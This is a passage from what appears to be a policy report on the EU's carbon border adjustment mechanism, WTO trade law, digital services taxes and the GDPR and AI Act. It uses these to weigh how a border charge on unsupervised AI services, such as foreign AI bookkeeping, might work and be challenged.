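In its economic programme for 2024 to 2026, Turkey promised an emissions trading system compatible with CBAM. Taiwan adopted a carbon pricing law in 2023, partly because of CBAM, and provided for its own border charge. Mehling and colleagues also cite press reports that link CBAM to carbon pricing plans in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Vietnam and several other countries. They calculate that new systems in five countries, together with an expansion of China's, could cover another 12.5% of global emissions. CBAM itself covers 0.15% to 0.6% of global emissions.

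These countries might have adopted carbon prices anyway, as Mehling and colleagues acknowledge. The coverage figure also doesn't indicate how high the prices will be. Governments could collect a carbon price only on exports to Europe, quietly refund it, or rename an existing fuel tax.

The rules of November 2026 address much of this. They recognise the carbon pricing systems in Turkey, China, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom, among others, but a foreign carbon price counts only if it applies to goods sold at home as well as to exports. Refunds and free permits reduce the deduction from the border charge. Neder expects the deduction for China's carbon price to be very small because Chinese firms receive so many free permits.

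Requiring a foreign carbon price to cover domestic sales makes it more useful to the climate but less attractive to adopt. If a country sells a tenth of its steel to the EU, a higher carbon price lets it keep revenue that would otherwise go to the EU on that tenth, but raises costs on the other nine tenths. Clausing and colleagues found a similarly weak incentive for China in their simulation. CBAM is probably a good reason to set up a trading system, but a much weaker reason to set a high price in it.

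### The fairness objection

At the UN climate summit in December 2023, Brazil, South Africa, India and China asked for a discussion of "unilateral and coercive" trade measures such as CBAM. They argued that such measures violate the Paris Agreement and undermine cooperation. Their complaint rests on the UN climate convention's principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which the rich countries that industrialised first should do more. CBAM charges the same price per tonne of emissions whether the steel comes from India or the United States. India has also threatened to challenge the scheme at the World Trade Organization (see the next section).

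Another complaint is that the Commission grants deductions only for explicit carbon prices. If a country cuts emissions by closing old furnaces or requiring cleaner ones, its steelmakers receive no deduction, even if they spend as much as they would under a carbon tax. Critics cited by Mehling and colleagues see this as pressure to copy Europe's policy, when the Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own.

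The paperwork is also a burden. Moore cites a consultation in which South American exporters said much of the required information was hard to obtain and would take expensive investment in measurement. A small exporter in a poor country can't spread that expense over millions of tonnes as a large steel company can, so it may end up paying the charge on default values that overstate its emissions.

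The EU replies that CBAM charges importers only what European producers pay, and that a country with its own carbon price can keep the money. If poor countries were exempt, steelmakers could also avoid the charge by building mills there. Cleaner foreign producers may even gain from the scheme, as Neder's figures for China suggest.

None of this helps an exporter that cannot afford to measure its emissions or clean up its plant. Moore suggests spending some of the revenue on climate projects in developing countries. Cornago and Berg, of the Centre for European Reform, want the EU to help trading partners design carbon prices and to support cleaner industry there with money and technology. The EU has not committed its CBAM revenue to this. According to IEEP, the Commission refused to reserve CBAM revenue for foreign climate aid because EU budget rules discourage tying income to a purpose. The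 Commission then proposed to use a quarter of the revenue for European industry, taken from the share that member states keep. That makes the charge look more like protection and strengthens the fairness objection.

### Too early to measure

CBAM has applied to imports for less than a year, and its effect on leakage is still unknown. Researchers do not yet have verified emissions for most imports because the first full set of declarations will not arrive until September 2027. The estimate that the 50-tonne exemption keeps 99% of emissions in the scheme is based on default values and will need revision.

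The early data will also reflect a mild version of the policy, because importers still receive a large deduction for free permits and European mills still receive the permits themselves. If imports hardly change in 2026 and 2027, that will be little evidence of what will happen in 2034. Decisions about where to build new furnaces will take even longer to show up. When cleaner imports appear in the declarations, they could mean that foreign mills cut their emissions, or only that cleaner mills now sell to Europe while dirtier ones sell elsewhere. Distinguishing the two will require data on the steel that foreign mills sell outside Europe, which importers do not have to report.

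### What a border measure on AI would inherit

A border measure on unsupervised AI work would face several of the same administrative problems as CBAM, because buyers cannot see whether the work was supervised, just as they cannot see a product's embedded emissions. This is an inference from CBAM's design.

AI autonomy would be harder to measure than carbon emissions, which are a physical quantity that European verifiers had almost two decades of practice checking under the EU ETS before CBAM began. A regulator could ask a foreign accounting firm for records of who approved each entry, but software could produce such records at almost no cost, and even a real record that an accountant clicked "approve" would not show that she had read the entry.

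A regulator could treat every foreign service as unsupervised unless the supplier proved otherwise. Small suppliers would then have to choose, as small steel exporters do, between an expensive audit and an unfavourable assumption. Exempting small buyers would also leave a larger share of imports uncovered than it does for steel, because a few companies import most of Europe's steel, while thousands of shops and restaurants might each buy a little foreign bookkeeping.

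Shuffling would be easy. A foreign firm with ten human reviewers and clients in many countries could assign all ten to clients in the jurisdiction with the limit and let AI agents handle everyone else's accounts alone. The firm would honestly meet the requirement, but no more of its work would receive human review than before. If the harm is local, the limit would still protect people in that jurisdiction, unlike the shuffling of steel, which does not help the climate.

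The Indian objection would apply more strongly to credits for foreign limits on AI autonomy. The EU can subtract a refund from a carbon price because both are sums of money. A government granting credit for another country's AI limit would have to judge whether ten minutes of review by a junior clerk there was equivalent to five minutes by a licensed accountant at home.

The scope of the charge would probably grow too. If it applied to bookkeeping, a foreign firm could avoid it by selling a complete financial report that includes the bookkeeping, just as a carmaker could avoid a charge on doors by shipping finished cars. Extending the charge to financial reports would then raise costs for the banks and insurers that buy them, and they might also ask for protection.

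Exporters would gain the least from a similar charge on imported services. More than three years after CBAM became law, the EU still has no export rebate, even though steelmakers have a carbon cost per tonne from which to calculate one, which accounting firms would lack. An accounting firm that earned most of its fees from foreign clients would get almost nothing from a charge on imported bookkeeping, however well it was enforced.

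## Trade law and retaliation against border measures

Countries whose exporters pay a border charge can bring a case against it at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose treaties limit how members may treat each other's exports, or they can retaliate. Steel comes under the WTO's rules on goods, while most work done by AI would come under its rules on services.

### When a border charge counts as a tax

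Under Article II of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty on trade in goods, each member sets a ceiling on its tariff for each product. If the EU's ceiling for a type of steel is zero, a new duty of €48 a tonne breaks the EU's commitment, whatever its purpose.

Article II:2(a) makes an exception for a charge equivalent to an internal tax on "like" domestic products, which allows a government to collect its alcohol duty on imported whisky at the port. Under Article III, internal taxes on imports may not exceed those on like domestic products, and other regulations may not treat imports less favourably. Article I forbids a member to favour one foreign country's goods over another's.

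*The CBAM Regulation and US BCA proposals* (Magnaghi, 2026) describes Article II:2(a) as a bridge between the rules on tariffs and those on internal taxes. To decide which rules apply, WTO panels look at what triggers the payment. It is a border charge if the importer owes it because the goods entered the country, and an internal charge if the importer owes it because someone sold or used the goods there. Lawyers still disagree about which kind of charge CBAM is.

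Another difficulty for the EU is that European steelmakers need permits instead of paying a carbon tax. A panel might decide that this is regulation rather than taxation, in which case Article II:2(a) would not cover CBAM. Magnaghi thinks the bills in the US Congress that pair a border charge with an equivalent domestic carbon price would qualify more easily. She treats the Foreign Pollution Fee Act separately because it would charge imports without any carbon price at home. A border charge for AI would resemble that bill, since a limit on AI autonomy is a regulation rather than a tax.

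Export rebates raise the same question. WTO rules let governments refund sales taxes on exported goods but prohibit subsidies that depend on exporting. A carbon rebate is therefore fairly safe if the carbon price counts as a tax on the product, and probably illegal if it does not. A government could not describe paying accounting firms for their human reviewers' wages as a tax refund.

### Identical products made in different ways

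WTO panels usually decide whether two products are "like" by comparing their physical properties, uses, customs classification and consumers' tastes. Two identical steel beams would probably count as like even if one came from a much dirtier mill. In the example from earlier sections, with a carbon price of $50, the home mill pays $100 per tonne of steel and the foreign mill pays $120. A complainant would call the extra $20 discrimination. The importing government would answer that both mills pay $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

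In 1991, a GATT panel ruled for Mexico in a similar dispute. The United States had banned Mexican tuna because the fishing fleet's nets killed too many dolphins. The panel reasoned that the rules on internal regulation concern products as such, and that the way the tuna was caught did not change the product. GATT's members never adopted the report, so it has no legal force, but lawyers have argued about it since.

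Many exporting countries fear that if an importer may treat goods differently because of how they were made abroad, it could also demand that exporters copy its labour law or energy policy. But most of the climate damage from steel occurs during production, so a rule based only on the finished product could not address it.

### Shrimp and sea turtles

A measure that breaks these rules can still be lawful under the general exceptions in Article XX. These include measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health, and measures relating to the conservation of exhaustible natural resources, if the government also restricts its own producers or consumers. The measure must then satisfy the article's opening clause, which forbids disguised restrictions on trade and arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail.

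The leading case is *US–Shrimp*. Sea turtles drown in shrimp nets, so the United States required its own trawlers to fit a device that lets turtles escape. A 1989 law also barred shrimp from countries that the US government had not certified as protecting turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained, and in 1998 a panel ruled in their favour. It thought the trading system would break down if members could make access to their markets depend on exporters' policies.

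The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels, rejected that reasoning later the same year. It accepted that turtles were an exhaustible resource and that the law was a genuine conservation measure. It also found that the United States had a sufficient connection to the turtles because they migrate and some pass through American waters. The United States still lost under the opening clause because of how it had applied the law.

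American officials had in effect required other countries to copy the US programme, whatever their own conditions. They turned away shrimp from uncertified countries even when the trawler had used the approved device. The United States had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but made no comparable effort with the four complainants. It had given some Caribbean countries three years to adapt but gave the complainants only four months.

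The United States kept the law and changed its guidelines. A country could now qualify with a different but comparably effective programme, and individual shipments could qualify if the trawler had used the device. American officials also offered technical help and opened talks with countries around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia challenged the revised scheme and lost in 2001. The Appellate Body held that the United States had to negotiate seriously but did not have to reach an agreement before acting.

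CBAM has some of the flexibility that helped the revised American scheme survive, because importers can use the verified emissions of an individual mill. But, as its critics complain, it gives no credit for climate policies other than a carbon price, which is close to the rigidity that made the first American scheme fail.

Magnaghi expects four features of CBAM to conflict with the non-discrimination rules: the choice of products, the exemptions for certain countries, the calculation of emissions and the credit for foreign carbon prices. The EU exempts countries that belong to the EU ETS or have fully linked their own system to it, which few poor countries could do. She argues that panels should read the opening clause in light of the principle that rich countries owe more climate action than poor ones. She wrote in 2023 and early 2024, so her analysis does not cover the 50-tonne exemption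 or the crediting rules of November 2026.

The exceptions in trade law do not cover protecting an industry from foreign competition. A government therefore weakens its legal case if it defends its border charge as a way to save steel jobs or spends the revenue on domestic industry.

The location of the harm therefore matters legally for limits on AI. A country could say that a dangerous autonomous system abroad threatens its own hospitals, much as the United States could point to turtles in its own waters. It would have more trouble justifying a charge imposed on Texan furniture because the factory lets software dismiss its staff. It might invoke the exception for public morals. In a 2014 case about an EU ban on seal products, the Appellate Body accepted that Europeans' moral objections to the way hunters kill seals could bring the ban under that exception. The EU still lost under the opening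 clause, partly because it had applied an exemption for indigenous hunters unevenly.

### Russia's complaint against CBAM

Russia brought the first major legal challenge to CBAM at the WTO in May 2025. According to S&P Global, Russia called CBAM and the EU ETS "highly trade-restrictive and discriminatory mechanisms" that the EU had set up under the pretext of climate policy. The Climate Litigation Database lists GATT and the WTO agreements on subsidies and import licensing among the rules at issue.

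The EU declined Russia's request for consultations, citing the war against Ukraine. In July 2026 it also objected to Russia's first request for a panel, according to the EU diplomatic service's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (EEAS, 2026). A defendant can block a panel only once. After a second request the panel is established automatically, according to dpa-AFX's *WTO prüft Russlands Vorwürfe gegen EU-Handelsregeln* (2026), and this happened on 25 September 2026.

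The EU will take part in the WTO dispute Russia brought over the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), but will deal only with the panel and not with Russia directly, according to EUROMETAL's *WTO establishes CBAM dispute panel at Russia’s request* (2026). The EU says it is confident that both CBAM and the free allocation of emissions allowances comply with WTO rules. bangkokbiznews' *‘รัสเซีย’เปิดศึกกติกาคาร์บอน‘ยุโรป ’ WTOสั่งสอบ‘CBAM–ระบบ ETS’* (2026) reports that Thailand and 17 other economies have reserved the right to take part as third parties.

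Russia also claims that free permits are an illegal export subsidy. Garg (2026) explains in *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO* that an industry qualifies as exposed to leakage if an indicator exceeds 0.2. The indicator combines the industry's emissions relative to its value added with its imports plus exports relative to the size of the European market. Suppose the two parts are multiplied, and an industry emits 1 kilogram of carbon dioxide per euro of value added. If its imports equal 10% of the market and its exports 20%, it scores 0.3 and qualifies. Without the exports, it would score 0.1 and would not qualify.

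Exports can therefore help an industry qualify for free permits, which is the core of Russia's argument. But a mill in a qualifying industry receives free permits for all the steel it makes, including steel it sells at home, and an industry can qualify on imports alone. Under the subsidy agreement, a subsidy is also not an export subsidy merely because exporters receive it. Russia's claim looks weak on this point, though the panel has not yet considered it.

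Even a clear ruling might not settle the matter. The EU told WTO members in July that the organization has not guaranteed a binding appeal since 11 December 2019. The United States had blocked the appointment of judges until the Appellate Body had too few to hear cases. The losing side can therefore keep a panel's report from taking legal force by filing an appeal that the Appellate Body cannot hear. Some members have agreed on a substitute appeal process for disputes among themselves.

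Russian exporters may gain little from any ruling. The EU says it has suspended its WTO obligations towards Russia to protect its essential security interests, and that Russia cannot rely on WTO rules for better access while the war lasts. A ruling would probably matter more to India or China, which could cite its reasoning in complaints of their own.

### Why most AI work counts as a service

The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) applies when a firm in Singapore uses an AI agent to prepare accounts for a client in Munich, because no goods cross a border. An imported robot is still a good, and WTO members have never agreed whether a software download is a good or a service.

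GATS divides trade into four "modes of supply". *Taxing Cross-Border Services* (Hebous, Crowley and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), describes them as supply across a border, a customer travelling abroad, a supplier's branch or affiliate in the customer's country, and a person travelling there to do the work. The Singapore firm uses the first mode. If it opened a Munich office, it would use the third, and Germany might have promised different treatment for that mode.

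GATT's main rules apply to all goods, but two of the most important GATS obligations bind a country only in the sectors it has listed, and only as far as it has promised. The market access obligation prohibits certain limits, such as a cap on the number of suppliers or transactions, and the national treatment obligation prohibits treating foreign suppliers worse than domestic suppliers of like services. A country that has made no commitment on bookkeeping can ban or tax foreign bookkeeping, as long as it generally treats all foreign countries alike.

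If the country has made a full commitment under GATS, a rule that a person must approve every entry, whoever keeps the books, would probably survive a legal challenge because it does not cap suppliers or transactions. If the rule required the reviewer to live in the country, foreign firms could argue that it favoured domestic ones. A levy that only foreign firms paid would be even harder to defend. The government could reply that domestic firms bear an equal burden in reviewers' wages, but GATS has no equivalent of GATT's Article II:2(a), and no WTO panel has ruled on such a levy.

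Whether supervised and unsupervised bookkeeping are "like" services is also unsettled. The two sets of accounts may be identical, as the steel beams were. But clients often pay an accountant partly to check the figures, so how the work is done may be part of what they buy. That would make it easier than with steel to argue that the two services are different.

GATS has its own exceptions in Article XIV, including for measures necessary to protect public morals, public order, or human, animal or plant life or health. The public order exception applies only when there is a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. A rule on AI agents that operate power grids might meet that standard, but a rule on agents that do bookkeeping probably would not. A government could try to defend the bookkeeping rule under another exception, which covers measures necessary to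 enforce otherwise lawful rules, including rules against fraud. The opening clause of Article XIV is almost the same as that of GATT's exceptions.

### Antigua's online casinos

*US–Gambling* tested a ban on remote services against those exceptions. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with fewer than 100,000 people, had built an online casino industry that served American customers. US federal laws prohibited much of this business, and Antigua filed a WTO complaint in 2003.

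The United States argued that it had never promised to open its gambling market. Its list of commitments included "other recreational services (except sporting)", and the Appellate Body ruled in 2005 that this covered gambling, regardless of what American negotiators had intended. It also held that a complete ban on remote supply amounts to a quota of zero and therefore breaks a market-access commitment.

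The United States then defended the bans on grounds of public morals and public order, and largely succeeded. The Appellate Body accepted that the bans were necessary to deal with risks such as money laundering, fraud and gambling by minors. The panel had faulted the United States for not first seeking a solution with Antigua, but the Appellate Body disagreed because talks with an uncertain outcome are not an alternative to a ban.

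But the opening clause again decided the outcome. The United States lost on that point because it had not shown that its bans applied equally to foreign and domestic companies. Another federal law, on horse racing, appeared to let American companies take bets remotely across state lines.

Antigua gained little from winning, because the United States did not change its laws. In 2007 arbitrators let Antigua retaliate by up to $21 million a year; it had asked for $3.4 billion. Tariffs on American goods would have hurt Antigua's consumers, so the arbitrators allowed it to suspend protection for American copyrights and other intellectual property instead. The United States also set out to withdraw its commitment on gambling, which GATS permits if a country negotiates compensation with the members affected.

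Many governments made their commitments on accounting and computer services in the 1990s without AI agents in mind, but they cannot safely assume that AI falls outside them. In 2009 the Appellate Body ruled that China's commitment on distributing sound recordings covered music sold online, although China said it had meant only physical products such as discs.

A limit on AI autonomy would be easier to defend than the American gambling ban in one respect. A foreign bookkeeper could keep serving customers remotely if it hired human reviewers, whereas Antigua's casinos could not have changed anything to satisfy the ban. The limit would be harder to defend if it exempted domestic firms. A legislature that required human approval for all bookkeeping but excused domestic banks would repeat the American mistake over horse racing.

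### Customs duties on data

In 1998 WTO members agreed not to impose customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they renewed this moratorium for more than 25 years. Hebous and colleagues report that it expired on 30 March 2026, after ministers meeting in Cameroon could not agree on how long to extend it. Some wanted up to five more years, and others preferred a shorter extension with an earlier review. The WTO's General Council again took no decision at its meeting on 5 and 6 October, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*, so the moratorium remained lapsed.

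A member with no other commitment on the subject may now charge customs duty on a software download without breaking the moratorium. No country had done so by July. Members never defined "electronic transmissions", which most people take to include software, films, music, games and design files. It is unclear whether the term covers accounts that an AI agent prepares abroad and sends over the internet.

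The moratorium applied only to customs duties. Governments could already regulate AI services or tax them internally, and they still can. GATS commitments also remain in force, so a duty on foreign bookkeeping could violate national treatment.

Many countries have also promised elsewhere not to impose customs duties on digital products sent electronically. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars these duties but allows internal taxes. Hebous and colleagues count 23 WTO members that have joined a statement pledging not to impose such duties on one another. Several recent US trade deals also commit the partner country to support a permanent moratorium.

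A separate agreement on electronic commerce would make the ban permanent among its participants. It had 67 participants by October, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026). Opponents have blocked its recognition as a WTO agreement, so participants are carrying it out through interim arrangements. The United States, Brazil, India and Pakistan have questioned its status, as Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports. In October the United States also objected to the WTO's director-general acting as the agreement's official keeper, and the EU defended her.

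The lapse therefore matters most for countries outside these agreements, though they would earn little from a duty. Hebous and colleagues cite estimates that tariffs on digital products that have replaced physical imports would bring in 0.01% to 0.33% of government revenue. Value added tax (VAT) on the same transactions could raise at least as much.

VAT could also be a practical model for a charge on foreign AI services, which customs officers cannot stop at a port. Governments collect VAT on imported services either from the business that buys them or from the foreign seller, which registers with the tax office. More than 60 countries use the second method for online services and cheap imported goods.

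### Digital services taxes

Governments have already tried charging foreign digital companies through digital services taxes. In 2019, France introduced a 3% tax on revenue from targeted advertising and from online platforms that connect users. It applied only to companies, most of them American, with digital revenue of at least €750 million worldwide and €25 million in France.

These taxes fall on revenue rather than profit. If a platform has €100 million in revenue and a €10 million profit in France, a 3% tax takes €3 million, or 30% of the profit. If the profit is only €2 million, the tax is larger than the profit.

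Hebous and colleagues find that countries that adopted digital services taxes imported fewer digital services afterward. They take this as a sign that companies passed the tax on to consumers and business customers rather than only accepting lower profits. For example, Google added a 2% fee to advertisements shown in the United Kingdom after the British tax began. However, the finding is an association, and recorded imports could also fall if companies began billing customers through a local subsidiary.

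A tax meant to reach foreign profits fails if customers bear it through higher prices, but a charge meant to protect domestic accountants works only if it makes foreign bookkeeping more expensive. The IMF paper therefore gives some reason to think that a charge on foreign AI services would shift business to domestic firms, with their customers paying for it.

#### American retaliation

The United States treated the French tax as discrimination against its companies. In 2020 it announced tariffs of 25% on $1.3 billion of French goods, including cosmetics and handbags, and then suspended them. In 2021 several European governments agreed to drop their taxes once a global deal took effect. That deal, which would give countries a share of the profits that the largest multinationals earn in their markets, has since stalled.

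Canada went ahead with a 3% tax that applied retroactively to revenue from 2022 onward. On 27 June 2025, President Donald Trump broke off trade talks over the tax. Two days later, just before the first payments were due, Canada announced that it would withdraw the tax, and talks resumed. But Trump broke them off again in October over a television advertisement.

In August 2025 Trump also threatened to impose higher tariffs on countries that kept digital taxes or regulations, and to restrict exports of American chips to them. The United States has since sought promises on these policies in trade deals. In October 2025, for example, Malaysia and Cambodia signed agreements ruling out digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies.

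The dispute was still unresolved in the second half of 2026. In July, Hebous and colleagues found that there was no comprehensive global agreement and that the number of national taxes was growing. They expect overlapping rules and more double taxation if this continues.

#### Quasi-tariff or ordinary tax?

The American complaint has some merit. The revenue thresholds exempt most domestic companies, and the taxes cover the lines of business in which American firms are strongest. When a foreign company pays a tax on its sales that most of its local rivals do not, the tax has much the same effect as a tariff.

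Defenders answer that the taxes do not depend on nationality and that large European companies pay them too. Hebous and colleagues trace the problem to tax rules from 1928, under which a country can usually tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a physical presence there. A platform can now earn millions from French users without opening an office in France. Without a new kind of tax, France may collect very little from such a company while taxing a local competitor in full.

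The dispute has lasted partly because both accounts fit the facts. Hebous and colleagues prefer to rely more on VAT, which gives trading partners less to object to because it treats domestic and foreign sellers alike. But VAT would not help an industry compete under limits on AI autonomy. If a domestic accounting firm charges $100 because it pays for human review and a foreign firm charges $20, a 20% VAT raises the prices to $120 and $24, leaving the foreign firm far cheaper. A charge that closed the gap would have to fall mainly on foreign firms, so it would look like a tariff.

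A rule that required human review from every seller in the market would be easier to defend as ordinary regulation. It could still draw retaliation, since Trump's threat covered digital regulations as well as taxes. WTO law offers little protection against such pressure, and Canada gave up its tax before any tribunal had ruled on it. A threat to withhold chips would put especially strong pressure on a country that needs them to run its own AI.

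## How AI firms and governments have responded to unequal rules

A company that faces a stricter rule in one market than in others has four main options. It can move the regulated work elsewhere, keep its product out of the strict market, follow the strict rule everywhere, or press the government to weaken the rule. Only moving the work closely resembles carbon leakage, and it is the hardest of the four to observe. Limits on AI autonomy are too new to have produced much evidence, so the best measurements come from an older digital rule.

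### Data protection, apps and investment

The EU enacted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016 and began enforcing it in May 2018. Companies must let people see, correct and erase their personal data, and fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue. GDPR is largely a market-access rule, because it covers any company that offers goods or services to people in the EU. A developer who moves from Berlin to Boston must still follow it to serve German users.

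In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. NBER, which issued the paper, puts that fall at 47% in its summary, *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*.

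The number of new apps that became successful also fell, by more than 40%, so the loss was not limited to apps that hardly anyone would have used. Janßen and colleagues modelled how users choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them, and estimate that in the long run GDPR reduces both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third. That estimate leaves out the value of privacy, which the law was meant to protect, and the remaining apps did become less intrusive. Other changes in the industry could also explain part of the fall, because the app store serves the whole world and few apps were unaffected by GDPR and so available for comparison.

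The lost apps are a drawback of the rule, but they are not leakage. Their developers abandoned them instead of moving them to a country with weaker privacy law, so the intrusive data collection did not reappear elsewhere.

Investment can move more easily. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared EU venture deals, in which investors buy stakes in young companies, with deals in the United States and the rest of the world. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*, the monthly number of EU deals fell sharply relative to the others within a year of the GDPR's enforcement.

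The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding* reports that an early draft found 17.6% fewer deals and 39.6% less money per deal, which together would halve total investment. But the same draft estimated a loss of $3.38 million from an average of $23.18 million raised each week per member state and technology category, or about 15%. The estimates probably differ because they give different weights to large and small markets. AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR* reports that the published version found a fall of 36% relative to American and other startups.

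A relative figure also overstates Europe's loss if the money went to the countries in the comparison. Suppose investors put $100 million each into the EU and the United States, then a new EU rule leads them to move $10 million from the EU to the United States. The EU now receives $90 million and the United States $110 million. European investment has fallen by 18% relative to American investment, although Europe lost only 10%. If investors had kept the $10 million in the bank, the relative fall would also have been 10%. A government worried about losing business to rivals needs to know whether the money moved to them or went uninvested.

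*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that American investors made fewer deals and invested less in the EU after May 2018, especially in newer companies and those that depend on data. These investors turned towards ventures closer to home, but they also joined more deals led by European investors, which offset part of the decline.

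This is fairly good evidence that a strict digital rule can redirect business, and it fits the carbon studies, in which investment moved more clearly than trade. It is much weaker evidence that the harm moved too, because the amount invested in American startups instead of European ones does not measure how much personal data the American startups go on to misuse.

### AI products that reached Europe late

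AI companies have repeatedly launched products later in the EU than elsewhere. Google opened its Bard chatbot to most of the world in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, while Ireland's data-protection regulator asked for more information. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to work with rivals' products. The features reached European iPhones in April 2025.

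These delays do not show what a limit on AI autonomy would do. Apple objected to a competition law, Google's delay concerned privacy, and the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems had not begun to apply. Companies that want a rule changed also have a reason to blame it for delays they might have needed anyway. Some interruptions were also short. After Italy's data-protection authority acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored the service about four weeks later with new privacy notices and an age check.

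Meta's case shows how withholding a product can hurt domestic firms more than their customers. In September 2024 Meta released Llama 3.2, a family of AI models that other companies could download and build into their own products. The licence for the models that could interpret images excluded companies based in the EU but let people there use products that others had built with those models. A software company in New York could therefore build a product with the models and sell it in Paris, where local competitors were barred from using them.

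A limit on AI autonomy could have a similar effect. If the developer of an autonomous bookkeeping agent decides that adding an approval step for one small country is not worth the trouble, accountants there lose the agent altogether. This puts them at a larger disadvantage against foreign firms than paying a human reviewer would, because they have to do the work by an older method.

### Following the strict rule everywhere

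Companies sometimes adopt the EU's rules worldwide, and other governments sometimes copy them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels Effect. Two years before the EU adopted the AI Act, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) used her work to forecast which parts of the Act would spread.

Whether a company sells the EU version of its product everywhere depends on how much a second version would save and how much it would cost. Suppose a separate version for customers outside the EU would cost a developer $5 million a year to maintain, and the EU version costs $2 more per customer per year to provide. With 1 million customers outside the EU, the second version would save only $2 million a year, so the developer would sell the EU version to everyone. With 10 million, it would save $20 million a year, so the developer would keep both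 versions.

Siegmann and Anderljung expected separate versions of some AI products to be expensive, because developers may have to change a basic feature early on and then maintain two sets of technology. They thought large American companies were especially likely to offer the EU version elsewhere for high-risk systems such as medical devices, some systems for managing workers and certain legal technology. They thought companies were less likely to do this for credit scoring and government uses, where markets are more regional.

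They expected requirements on risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to spread most readily. Human oversight is not on that list, and the arithmetic above suggests why it might not spread. Human review adds a wage cost to every task, so dropping it for foreign customers saves a lot of money. A developer can often do that by changing a setting, so a separate version for those customers costs almost nothing.

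Article 14's design requirements are more likely to spread beyond the EU. A developer has to build a stop button or a clear output display only once, and may as well include it everywhere. But a customer in Ohio still decides whether anyone watches the display.

Four years later, the forecast has a mixed record, and its central claim is still untested.

| Forecast in 2022 | Position in December 2026 |
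|---|---|
| Companies will sell some EU-compliant high-risk systems elsewhere | Untested, because the main duties start in December 2027 |
| The EU may add rules for foundation models, which developers adapt for many uses | Correct: duties for "general-purpose" models began in August 2025 |
| Other countries will adopt some similar rules | Partly borne out: South Korea's law has duties for "high-impact" AI, while Japan's has no penalties |
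| The United States is unlikely to be stricter than the EU | Correct for federal law, but California is stricter on dismissals |
| There is a modest chance that labels on AI-generated content will spread from the EU | Hard to judge, because China required labels before the EU's duty applied |

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires human oversight of high-impact systems, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk ones. This similarity does not prove that the EU influenced the Korean law. Korean legislators could have reached that idea on their own, and their law differs from the AI Act in many other ways.

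The best sign that companies follow EU rules worldwide comes from general-purpose models. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, but Meta refused. Developers usually sell the same underlying model in many countries, so a risk assessment done for the EU also covers the model that Americans use. A rule that a person must approve each decision does not automatically extend to other countries in this way, because it applies to each use of the model rather than to the model itself.

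Siegmann and Anderljung also pointed out that a rule can spread only if it is stricter than other countries' rules in some respect. The EU has since weakened its position by postponing its high-risk duties. California's act on dismissals takes effect in July 2027, five months before the AI Act's duties for similar systems. Employers that adopt one standard of human review for all their staff may well choose California's. Siegmann and Anderljung considered a similar "California Effect" on American federal rules possible.

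### The postponement of the AI Act

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to suspend the AI Act's main duties for two years. The Commission refused. But on 19 November it submitted a proposal to amend the act, as Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set these dates:

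| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in Annex III, such as those that decide on promotion or dismissal | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The companies therefore got a delay of 16 months for the first group and 12 months for the second. They did not get a pause in the duties for general-purpose models, which began in August 2025 as planned.

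One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which had little to do with foreign competition. A company that follows the EU's official standards can presume that its system complies with the act, but most of those standards do not exist yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked two European standards bodies for them in 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. Without the standards, each company would have had to decide for itself what counts as adequate human oversight.

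The Council of the EU nevertheless presented the law mainly as help for European business. In *Artificial Intelligence*, its announcement of the vote, the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna called the law a step towards "a more competitive European Union". The announcement traces the change to two reports on the European economy, by the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi, and to a 2024 declaration in which EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution". The AI law was one of ten packages that the Commission had proposed since February 2025 to lighten regulation, in areas from farming to defence.

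It is hard to say how much the companies' lobbying achieved. Late standards would probably have forced some delay anyway, but they do not explain the other relief in the law, such as exempting machinery from direct application of the AI Act. The Commission can instead add AI requirements under the separate machinery regulation. The new law also tightened some rules, banning AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent and giving companies less time to start marking AI-generated content.

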